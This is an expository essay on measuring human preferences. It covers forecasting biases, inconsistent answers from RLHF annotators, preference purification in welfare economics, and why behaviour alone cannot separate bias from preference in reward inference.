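The **focusing illusion** is people's tendency to overrate the importance of whatever a question draws their attention to. In a 2006 study, Kahneman, Alan Krueger and colleagues asked working women to estimate how much of the time people at various incomes spend in a bad mood. They guessed 58 percent for household incomes below $20,000 and 26 percent for incomes above $100,000. The actual figures, from women who reported on their own day, were 32 and 20 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points rather than the 32 that the guesses implied.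 The question about the two jobs in Denver invites the same mistake, since respondents see two salaries side by side, a comparison they wouldn't face in daily life.

Kahneman later concluded, with Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers (2023), that happiness keeps rising with income for most people. So money may matter more than the 2006 study suggested, even if people still overestimate its effect on their mood. In another well-known study, Fritz Strack and colleagues reported in 1988 that students' happiness with life was closely related to how often they went on dates, but only if they were asked about dating first. But when Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi reviewed such experiments in 2005, they found that question order usually made little difference.

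People can mispredict how an event will make them feel. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure. On a 7-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 with tenure and 3.4 without it. People who had been granted or refused tenure in the previous five years reported about 5.2 and 4.7, respectively. A model fitted to the forecasts would predict a difference in happiness five times as large as the one people reported.

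Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that participants in many studies of this kind answer two different questions. When forecasting, people tend to think about how they will feel about the event, while those who report later describe their lives in general. When Levine's team made the questions match, forecasts were much more accurate. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. The size of the error is therefore uncertain, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace people's choices with their predictions of how happy they will be.

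**Neglect of duration.** Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water by one degree, which made it less unpleasant but still uncomfortable. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it included all the discomfort of the shorter trial plus another 30 seconds.

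Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a past experience mostly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to its length. A meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues (2022) supports this pattern. The students made a mistake by Bentham's standard, although someone who cares how experiences end could defend their choice. The result is a particular problem for modellers who follow Mill in relying on people who have tried both options, because these students had just tried both.

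### When there is no preference to report

The best-known evidence that people answer questions without having opinions comes from Philip Converse's (1964) study of political interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When people were asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, their answers agreed only weakly from one interview to another, and about as weakly over two years as over four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer interval would have produced more change. Converse concluded that fewer than 20 percent had a stable opinion and that the rest answered more or less at random. He called such answers *non-attitudes*. Christopher Achen (1975) objected that vague questions would produce the same instability in people who did have opinions.

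Asking people to explain their choices may not reveal non-attitudes. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot responses and then justify the choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91 percent of these 200 trials. One participant rejected a response and then praised it as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

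Participants may have had a preference even if they forgot which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Still, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a preference. Weak preferences also have a disproportionate effect on training. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels with the smallest difference between responses, as measured by the model, the reward model became almost useless. Reversing the 30 percent with the largest difference did much less damage.

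### Inconsistent answers in AI feedback

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable answers in two public datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbot responses during live conversations. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

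One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request reworded.

The percentages are less reliable than the examples because they depend on which pairs count as similar. In a wider pool of PRISM pairs that met the same threshold, 54.9 percent were inconsistent. For PluriHarms, the researchers used a looser threshold, which let in pairs of prompts that differ in substance. In one pair, one prompt was about winning the trust of children under 12 and the other was about winning the trust of 14-to-16-year-olds. The researchers classified about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs as cases where the annotator had given the worse prompt a clearly higher score, as a careful person should. The three pairs they judged equivalent are a fairer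 test, and in those the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to explain 44 cases in PRISM where the scores differed even though the prompt, response and chatbot were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot, 4 as confusion about the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. They did this by judgement, mainly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so a greeting was almost certain to count as a non-attitude. But the scores may have differed for other reasons. For example, people scored responses from several chatbots side by side at the start of a PRISM conversation, and a plain greeting may deserve a higher score next to bad replies than next to good ones. Because the researchers chose only cases where the scores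 differed, the proportions can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among answers in general.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators change the pooled result. They used another measure, which compares how much a person's harm scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of that person's scores. Removing the annotators who did worst on this measure reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the dataset stricter. The researchers infer that inconsistency skews scores towards permissiveness and does not average out.

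Concern about inconsistent annotators is reasonable, but measuring consistency by how little a person's scores vary within a theme can mislead. Someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 100 will look perfectly consistent, while someone who draws fine distinctions between those prompts will look less so. Chance also affects which verdicts change when some annotators are excluded. In simulations with panels of five, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators voted, but they also changed for 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

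Even a perfect measure of consistency could not show that an answer is correct, because people can give the same biased answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train a model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether doing so would improve the model.

### Collecting feedback as survey design

Survey researchers have spent decades on these problems. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because developers choose respondents, ask them questions and combine the answers. They find that current practice, judged as a survey, falls short on construct validity (whether the answers measure what the developer says they measure), on defining the population the raters are supposed to represent, and on aggregating and interpreting the answers. A developer who hasn't said whose preferences the raters stand for cannot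 tell whether a disagreement among them is an error or a difference the model should learn.

D'Alonzo and colleagues also compare RLHF to content moderation, because developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements. Instructions do reduce the number of ways people read a question. If a survey told everyone to judge the two jobs by their effect on health, people would agree more and give more consistent answers when asked again. But their answers would no longer show whether they think health is what matters in choosing a job, because whoever wrote the instructions had already decided that.

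## Whether there is a true preference behind a biased answer

Calling an answer biased implies that the person should have given a different one. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Suppose one customer, Joe, takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front. To remove the effect of the display, a modeller has to know what Joe would take without it, but the food on the counter always has to be arranged in some way.

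Prices raise the same problem. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers, although everyone could leave with either a mug or money. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But this doesn't tell us whether the sellers' price was too high or the choosers' too low, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), and we have no better reason to think the average, $5.12, is right.

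### What a fully informed person would want

One proposal is to ask what Joe would want if he knew all the relevant facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt (1979) counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures those facts. Joe's desire for the cake would count as rational if he still wanted it after picturing both its taste and what sugar does to his teeth in this way.

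But information can also change a person's situation, and with it what she has reason to want. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that if a person knew everything, she might have no desire left to read or learn. That doesn't show that reading is a waste of time for her now.

Peter Railton (1986) avoids this difficulty by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed version of him, free of errors in reasoning, would want his actual self to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to drink clear fluids, even though that self isn't thirsty. Similarly, someone with nothing left to learn could still want her ignorant self to read.

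Joe's adviser would know how much Joe would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, and he wouldn't be standing at the counter. But David Sobel (1994) doubted that one mind could hold everything such an adviser needs to know. To compare whole lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and what some lives are like depends on never having known the others. Someone who has lived in a modern city can't experience Amish life as a person who has known nothing else does. We could imagine the adviser living each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. He would then remember many verdicts, each formed with different tastes, and might have no proper way to weigh them. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might see our ordinary lives as we see life after severe brain damage, and wish his actual self dead.

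Connie Rosati (1995) objected that so much information would change the adviser's character. How someone reacts to a fact depends on their temperament and on what they already care about, and anyone who had vividly absorbed every fact would have a different personality from Joe's. It isn't obvious why Joe should care what such a person wants for him.

J. David Velleman (1988) raised a related problem for anyone hoping to escape framing. Facts have to reach the adviser in some form, such as a number, a picture or a story, and the form affects what people want. An adviser to McNeil's lung cancer patients would still have to read either the survival figures or the mortality figures.

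The best reply to Sobel is that most choices don't require a comparison of whole lives. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration, and Joe's needs to know about two desserts. This reply helps less with a choice between law and music, although a defender can accept that when an adviser can't rank two careers, neither is better. Railton can answer Rosati that the advice depends on facts about the actual person, so an adviser can be quite unlike Lonnie and still be right that he needs water. But the adviser also has to care about the right thing, and if we stipulate that he wants whatever is good for Lonnie, our definition of Lonnie's good is circular.

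Rosati (1996) later suggested that something can be good for a person only if she could care about it under ordinary favourable conditions, such as being awake, calm and thinking clearly. A survey can come much closer to those conditions than to full information. Neither standard guarantees an answer about Joe. Applying either one can correct a false belief, such as that the cake contains no sugar, but Joe may already know everything that matters about cake and fruit and still take whichever is in front.

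### How economists purify preferences

Behavioural economists have usually tried to correct specific errors instead of imagining a person who knows everything. In *preference purification*, they reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without reasoning errors, and measure welfare by those. Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They say they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

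Some economists use a model to separate a person's preferences from the biases in their answers. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues (2001) consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They propose that the doctor fit a model that includes the usual biases, then set those biases to zero and follow the preferences that remain.

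We can do something similar for Joe. Suppose that he takes the cake 88 percent of the time when it is at the front and 27 percent of the time when the fruit is. With β at 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the cake an advantage of 2 in the first display and −1 in the other. If the front position adds the same amount b to either food, and the cake's true advantage is d, then

d + b = 2 and d − b = −1,

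so d is 0.5 and b is 1.5. The purified Joe slightly prefers cake. But if the front position helps only the cake, his true advantage for cake is −1 and he prefers fruit, and his choices fit both assumptions equally well.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think there may be no true advantage to find. They start from the promise to make Joe better off by his own judgement, which means his purified preference must be a judgement he makes, not a fact about his body. If only his health mattered, the cafeteria's director could look up which food is healthier and ignore his preferences.

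The purified preference must also stay the same however the director arranges the counter. Thaler and Sunstein argue that she can't simply give customers what they want, since what they want depends on the arrangement. If their purified preferences depended on it too, she couldn't use them to decide how to arrange the food.

Purification therefore assumes that Joe would rank cake and fruit the same way in every display if he reasoned without error. Infante and colleagues call this assumed capacity the *inner rational agent*, because economists who rely on it treat Joe as a perfectly rational being trapped in a faulty psychological shell.

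They find no support for the assumption in psychology. A standard explanation of Joe's behaviour is that people give more weight to whatever catches their attention. This explains both why he takes the cake and why he takes the fruit, and calling one choice an error adds nothing to the explanation. The slow, reflective thinking that many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking is also a doubtful candidate for the inner agent. It evolved later and seems mostly to assist automatic thinking, so we have no reason to assume that it can produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

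Even perfect reasoning might not give Joe a stable preference. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each dessert would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. He also knows that moving a cake forward doesn't make it more valuable. But none of this needs to settle how much pleasure is worth how much health. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front and makes no error in reasoning by taking it, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

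If an economist insisted that a rational person must have a stable preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily. The invented preference would make him consistent, but we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

Careful thinkers do sometimes settle on a preference in this way. The economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle that asks people to choose between $500,000 for certain and a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain money and then the chance of $2.5 million. With the utility of winning nothing set at 0, the first choice implies that

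0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million),

and the second implies the reverse. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to develop the theory that these choices violate, made them himself. He then redescribed all the lotteries as draws from 100 numbered tickets, decided that he preferred the better chance of $500,000 in the second choice too, and wrote that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Someone else could reflect just as carefully and give up the certain $500,000 instead.

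The argument shows only that flawless reasoning may fail to produce a stable preference. If Joe had diabetes and cared far more about his health than about dessert, SuperReasoner would choose the fruit however the food was displayed. Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sometimes sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers who pay more than they need to would surely have preferred to pay less.

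Infante and colleagues do not object to modellers adjusting inconsistent answers to fit a utility function, as long as nobody presents the result as what people really wanted. They compare this to a model of unemployment that needs one home address for each job seeker, so the modeller assigns one even to people who have two homes or none.

### Regret, coherence and context

Informed preferences still have defenders. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) answers the argument about inner rational agents and other well-known objections. Hausman, who treats preferences as evidence of welfare, defends a limited use of purification. He describes a Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can surely say that this Joe would prefer the fruit if he were thinking clearly, and Hausman sees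 no need to assume an inner agent to reach that conclusion.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's (2016) reply, *'On the Econ within'*, fills in the story differently. Their Joe cares about his health, but also about life's small pleasures, and he thinks that people can be too strict about their resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake and had to settle for the fruit, he might have regretted that too. If we asked Joe whether he is more truly himself at the mirror or at the counter, his answer might depend on where he was when we asked.

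This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single regret as decisive. Still, regrets can differ in how long they last and in how many situations Joe feels them. If he regrets the cake for days, at home and at work, and would regret the fruit only while looking at the cake, a modeller has some reason to favour the fruit.

Defenders of purification have also tried to define purified preferences by coherence instead of correct reasoning. On this account, Joe's purified preferences are those of a coherent version of him who otherwise resembles him as closely as possible, whether or not any process in his head could produce them. Suppose that Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and knows that the choice is up to him, but intends to take the cake. He could become coherent with a single change, either by intending to take the fruit instead or by giving up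 on staying healthy.

The defenders break the tie with common knowledge, such as that health is usually good for people. This is reasonable if preferences are only evidence of welfare, because other evidence can then count too. But then we choose the fruit because of our view about health, not because of Joe's preferences. An economist who promised to make Joe better off by Joe's own judgement would have to qualify that promise to use this answer.

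Joe's true preference may itself depend on the display. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that whether choices are inconsistent depends on how the theorist divides up the options. If Joe thinks of his options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", then moving the food gives him different options, and his choices are inconsistent only to someone who treats the old and new options as the same.

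Even then, some of Joe's choices may need correcting. To tell which, the modeller has to find out why the display affects what he chooses. If Joe didn't notice the fruit behind the cake, we learn more about what he wants by pointing it out. If the staff put the freshest food at the front, he has a good reason to take it. If he saw both, couldn't decide and took the nearer one, his choice doesn't need correcting.

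### Four axioms that conflict

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* (2022) identifies four axioms behind the rival ways of inferring welfare from choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, formalise such principles and their relationship to choices that don't depend on context. Applied to Joe, the axioms are:

- **Normative individualism:** Cake can be better for Joe than fruit only if he would choose it over fruit in at least one context. If he would choose it in every context, it is better for him.
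- **Behavioural context-independence:** Joe makes the same choice in every context.
- **Normative context-independence:** Which food is better for Joe is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** In each context, the food that Joe chooses is the better one for him.

If Joe always chose the cake, all four could be true. Normative individualism would make the cake better for him in every context, which is what normative context-independence and consumer sovereignty require. But his choices vary, so behavioural context-independence is false. Consumer sovereignty then implies that cake is better for him when the cake is at the front and fruit is better for him when the fruit is at the front. This contradicts normative context-independence, so we have to give up either that or consumer sovereignty.

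Purifiers keep normative context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty, so at least one of Joe's choices must be a mistake. The axioms don't determine which one. Normative individualism permits either answer, because Joe chooses each food in some display. To decide, purifiers need a theory of error from outside the axioms. The 2022 paper has "an impossibility result" in its subtitle, but it concludes only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences "might be impossible".

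Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, in which we can defer to Joe's choice only if he knows about every irrelevant influence on it. If someone tells him about the display and he still happily chooses the cake, the display is no longer a reason to overrule him. Knowledge isn't always enough, since a smoker can know exactly what makes her light a cigarette and still wish it didn't.

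### Valuing opportunity instead

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden proposes an *opportunity criterion* that ranks sets of options, so he doesn't have to say which food is better for Joe. A person has more opportunity when he can choose from everything he could before and something else as well. If the cafeteria sold only cake and now sells fruit too, Joe has gained, whichever he takes and wherever the director puts the fruit. Moving the cake to the back doesn't change his opportunity, because he can still choose the same foods.

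Sugden's reasons are partly political. He thinks economists should address their advice to citizens, not to a benevolent planner, and should be able to show each citizen that a proposal is in his interest. A citizen who knows that his choices vary with how the options are displayed may still want to be free to make them.

The criterion doesn't require true preferences, but it leaves much unranked. It can't compare a counter offering cake and fruit with one offering cake and soup, because neither offers everything the other does. It also doesn't distinguish between a baker's attractive window and an advertisement aimed at people who can't stop eating. For someone who wants to know how well Joe's life is going, adopting this criterion means giving up on that question.

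Thoma agrees with Sugden that we can't assume a complete set of purified preferences. If these are actual states of mind, then everyone whose choices are inconsistent is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what people would prefer in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what those people want now. But Thoma thinks we can still rank options. She defends a method by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), who discard choices that are clearly mistaken and then rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Otherwise, they leave the two options unranked.

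Bernheim (2016) counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the information she had about the options and would otherwise have chosen differently. Joe makes such a mistake if he misreads a cake's label, thinks the cake is sugar-free, and takes it when he would otherwise have taken the fruit. But if he takes cake when cake is in front and fruit when fruit is in front, neither choice counts as a mistake, so the method doesn't rank cake against fruit.

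Sugden objects that a measure of welfare shouldn't ignore choices that depend on context. Thoma answers that what is good for Joe depends on his underlying desires, such as his desires for health and pleasure. If he chooses the same food in every context, those desires probably favour it clearly, but if his choice varies, they may be too vague to favour either food. This explains why consistent choices are better evidence of what is good for him, without assuming that an inner agent made them.

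The method is harder to apply to survey data than to Joe's case. People sometimes misclick, and with enough answers someone will choose each option, so a rule based on what people never choose would exclude almost nothing. A modeller could instead check whether one option wins a clear majority in every display, though this adds an assumption about random error. Thoma also questions whether even clear mistakes should be corrected. If respecting people's autonomy means deferring to them about their goals when they are wrong, it may also mean deferring to them about how to reach those goals.

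### Leaving some comparisons open

A utility function has to rank any two options or rate them as equally good. Suppose a woman is choosing between a small flat near open countryside and flats of various sizes in a block far from it. She would clearly choose the largest flat in the block over the one near the countryside, and clearly wouldn't choose the smallest. A utility function has to contain an exact size at which her preference changes, but her desires for space and for nature may not determine one.

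In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) grants for the sake of argument that a rational person would settle on an exact size. Otherwise, the woman might keep switching between flats and pay an agent's fee each time. But this only gives her a reason to settle on some size, not on a particular one. Until she does, there may be no fact about which flat is better for her. Economists commit the fallacy when they conclude that they can measure people's welfare precisely now because people should have precise preferences.

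The modeller may correct people who have done nothing against their own interests, or fill gaps in people's preferences with the modeller's own values. Thoma notes that writers on nudging tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier food. A cafeteria's managers may have good reasons to favour fruit, but if Joe is undecided, they should give those reasons openly and not claim to be carrying out his wishes.

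A modeller can represent an undecided comparison with a range of numbers. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that when people can't rank every pair of options, the data give an interval for each person's wellbeing instead of a point. A government that wants to help whoever is worst off still has to turn the intervals into a ranking. Burone and Decancq prove that any measure satisfying four axioms of their own must use a Hurwicz criterion, which in its usual form is

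α × lowest value + (1 − α) × highest value,

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that Joe's wellbeing is somewhere between 4 and 8 and his neighbour's is between 5 and 6. If α is 0.5, Joe scores 6 and the neighbour 5.5, so the neighbour is worse off. If α is 0.8, Joe scores 4.8 and the neighbour 5.2, so the government should help Joe first. The ranking changes when α passes 2/3, and nothing that either man said about his preferences can tell the government which side of 2/3 to choose.

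## Why choices alone cannot separate bias from preference

Suppose Joe does have a stable preference between cake and fruit. A modeller who sees only his choices can't tell which he prefers, because the same choices fit a preference for either food, depending on how the display affects him. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would be enough to determine its value, and Joe's preference is not identifiable from his choices alone.

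### Three people who make the same choices

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer what someone wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which is a utility function over actions in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including the biases. What the person does in every situation is then

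π = p(R).

The observer sees π and wants to know R, but p is also unknown. This is like trying to work out one of two numbers from only their product.

Suppose a café offers Mia cake or fruit, coffee or tea, and a seat by the window or by the door. She takes the cake, the coffee and the window seat, all of which the menu lists first. At least three people with different combinations of preference and bias would make the same choices.

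| Mia is | Utility of what she took | Utility of what she left | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option |
| Perverse | 0 | 1 | Takes the worse option |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes whatever is listed first |

Replacing Mia's fruit with a free slice of cake would benefit the rational Mia, harm the perverse one and make no difference to the indifferent one. The café could test for indifference by reversing the menu, but if Mia still took the cake, she might be indifferent and following some other cue, such as colour or habit. No experiment could distinguish the rational Mia from the perverse one, because they behave identically in every situation.

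The Bradley-Terry model has the same problem, since a gap d of 1 with β = 1 and a gap of −1 with β = −1 both give 73 percent. Modellers rule out the second possibility by assuming that β is positive. If they also allow for a bias b that adds to the gap, then with β = 1 the same 73 percent fits d = 1 and b = 0, d = 0 and b = 1, or d = −1 and b = 2.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in general, choices alone cannot separate bias from preference. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function entirely. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help. Caution can't help either, because whatever an AI system does on Mia's behalf, its actions fall short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall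 under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

Asking Mia what she prefers doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behavior. We normally assume that people try to answer truthfully, but that is an assumption about the planner.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule fails to separate bias from preference. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

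If a planner and a reward function explain Mia's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces that behaviour. A program that specifies the pair therefore needs only a short addition to produce her behaviour, so no explanation of this kind can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

A few more lines can also turn a program for Mia's behaviour into an explanation of it. In one such explanation, she wants nothing and her planner always outputs what she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward. A third changes the 1 to −1 and has the planner pick the action with the lowest reward. All three are about as simple as an explanation can be, but none would help someone who wanted to benefit Mia.

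Even if a modeller excludes these three by hand and keeps only explanations with realistic wants and biases, each remaining explanation has an opposite that is almost as simple. In the opposite, every reward changes sign and the planner responds to rewards in reverse, so the choices are the same. The modeller therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether cake is good or bad for Mia.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a realistic explanation is more complex than the three useless ones, because it has to specify which of Mia's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Her behaviour doesn't contain that information, and people disagree about it. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) presented Allais's puzzle about lotteries, people gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Suppose the realistic explanation takes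 10,000 more bits to describe than Mia's behaviour, and a useless one takes 100 more (both numbers are invented). A standard preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, which makes the useless one 2^9,900 times as probable as the realistic one.

This last step is a conjecture, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because if it is false, the realistic explanation merely ties with its rivals. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation has a one-letter name, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

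### Assumptions that people share

The explanation that rewards Mia for whatever she does assumes that people always do what they want, which is a strict version of revealed preference. It fits any behaviour and leaves no room for bias. To say that anyone has made a mistake, a modeller has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. They compare this to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

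Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies only to an observer who makes no such assumptions, and people make them all the time. If a man trips on the stairs, nobody concludes that he wanted to fall. Because people often agree about each other's wants and errors, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. These shared assumptions work well for interpreting a fall on the stairs, but less well for interpreting the choice between the two jobs in Denver.

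Researchers who correct for bias often state their assumption in a sentence. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), for example, assumes that people have true preferences and that their answers may obscure these preferences when a bias is likely.

Stuart Armstrong has also outlined a research agenda for choosing such assumptions and building a utility function from them. He starts from people's thoughts instead of their behaviour. Someone who thinks "I wish I were rich" or "I'd rather not walk down that alley" is comparing two situations that differ in one respect, and Armstrong calls this comparison a *partial preference*. He admits that facts about the world don't determine this definition. But two people who behave identically can have different thoughts, so the theorem about behaviour no longer applies.

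He would find partial preferences by asking people brief hypothetical questions that don't put them in an unusual state of mind, because people under enough pressure can come to endorse almost anything. He would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, and add them up, weighted by how strongly the person holds them. *Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, would raise or lower these weights.

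Suppose Joe's concern for his health gives fruit a weight of 3, his love of sweet things gives cake a weight of 4, and he wishes he cared less about sweet things. If this wish halves the weight on cake, fruit wins by 3 to 2. If it lowers the weight by only a tenth, cake wins by 3.6 to 3. Joe may have no view about how much his wish should count, so the modeller has to decide.

Armstrong accepts that many such decisions are arbitrary. He wants an adequate utility function, and hopes that any reasonable version would avoid disasters because it would include people's strong objections to them. Critics doubt that people's preferences extend so easily to new situations. Someone who values happy experiences may not know which unfamiliar creatures or machines have them. Some people's meta-preferences are also ignorant or cruel, and the method could give those much influence.

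### Evidence about how people decide

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show how evidence about a person's internal reasoning could help. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Instead of folding, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Her call fits both explanations, even though their utility functions are exact opposites in this hand.

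If we could see that Alice estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If she estimated it from Bob's manner and called because it was below half, we would conclude that she wanted Bob. But we would first have to know which brain activity represented her estimate. We could instead watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would have to assume that she still wants the same thing and knows how to get it.

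Reports of feelings are easier to collect than measurements of brain activity. Bernheim and colleagues proposed using these reports to distinguish Norma, who shares out of guilt, from Nora, who makes the same choices but enjoys sharing. The researchers also have to assume that people report their feelings accurately.

### Learning a bias where the answer is known

A modeller can also study people's mistakes when it is clear what they want. Nobody wants to pay more for the same electricity, so overpayments show how complicated tariffs mislead people. The modeller could then correct for the same mistakes in choices between pensions, where the best option is less obvious.

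Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried this with simulated people who moved around small grids, where some squares gave rewards and others penalties. Some gave in to temptation, some could plan only a few steps ahead, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that a step would take them where they intended. Half of them also behaved partly at random. A neural network first used 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how they planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new examples.

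Each set of inferred rewards was scored by the percentage of the maximum true reward that someone would collect by planning with it. The average score was 89.5 percent. The same network scored 79.7 percent when it learned from noisily rational people instead, and 67 percent when it learned from perfectly rational ones.

They also tried inferring the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards. This scored 86.4 percent when the network started by imitating a perfect planner and then adjusted to the data, but only 2.6 percent without that start. The version without the start had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, yet it was better at predicting behaviour. In new grids, it predicted 72.4 percent of a perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 63.6 percent for the version with the start.

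At the time, using a neural network to gain this flexibility reduced performance. For perfectly rational people, an exact planning method scored 98.1 percent, while the network that had learned from known rewards scored 86.9 percent. Better networks should reduce that loss, but the method would still assume that people err in the same way whether or not their goals are known. That assumption may not hold, since someone who misreads tariffs may think clearly about careers.

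A bias can help the modeller infer preferences if the modeller understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so the modeller learns nothing about the rewards from his path. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the modeller can tell which one he prefers.

### How much small errors matter

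All these approaches depend on a model of how people err, and a wrong model can lead to badly mistaken conclusions about what they prefer. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses it. She probably underestimated the work. A modeller who blames a weakness for short-term pleasures instead might conclude that she enjoys writing all night.

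*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred utilities. This matters because no model of a person will ever be exactly right. For any set of observed actions, the paper describes a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but wants something very different from what the observer infers. The example is contrived, since this person departs from the model only at the actions the observer happened to record.

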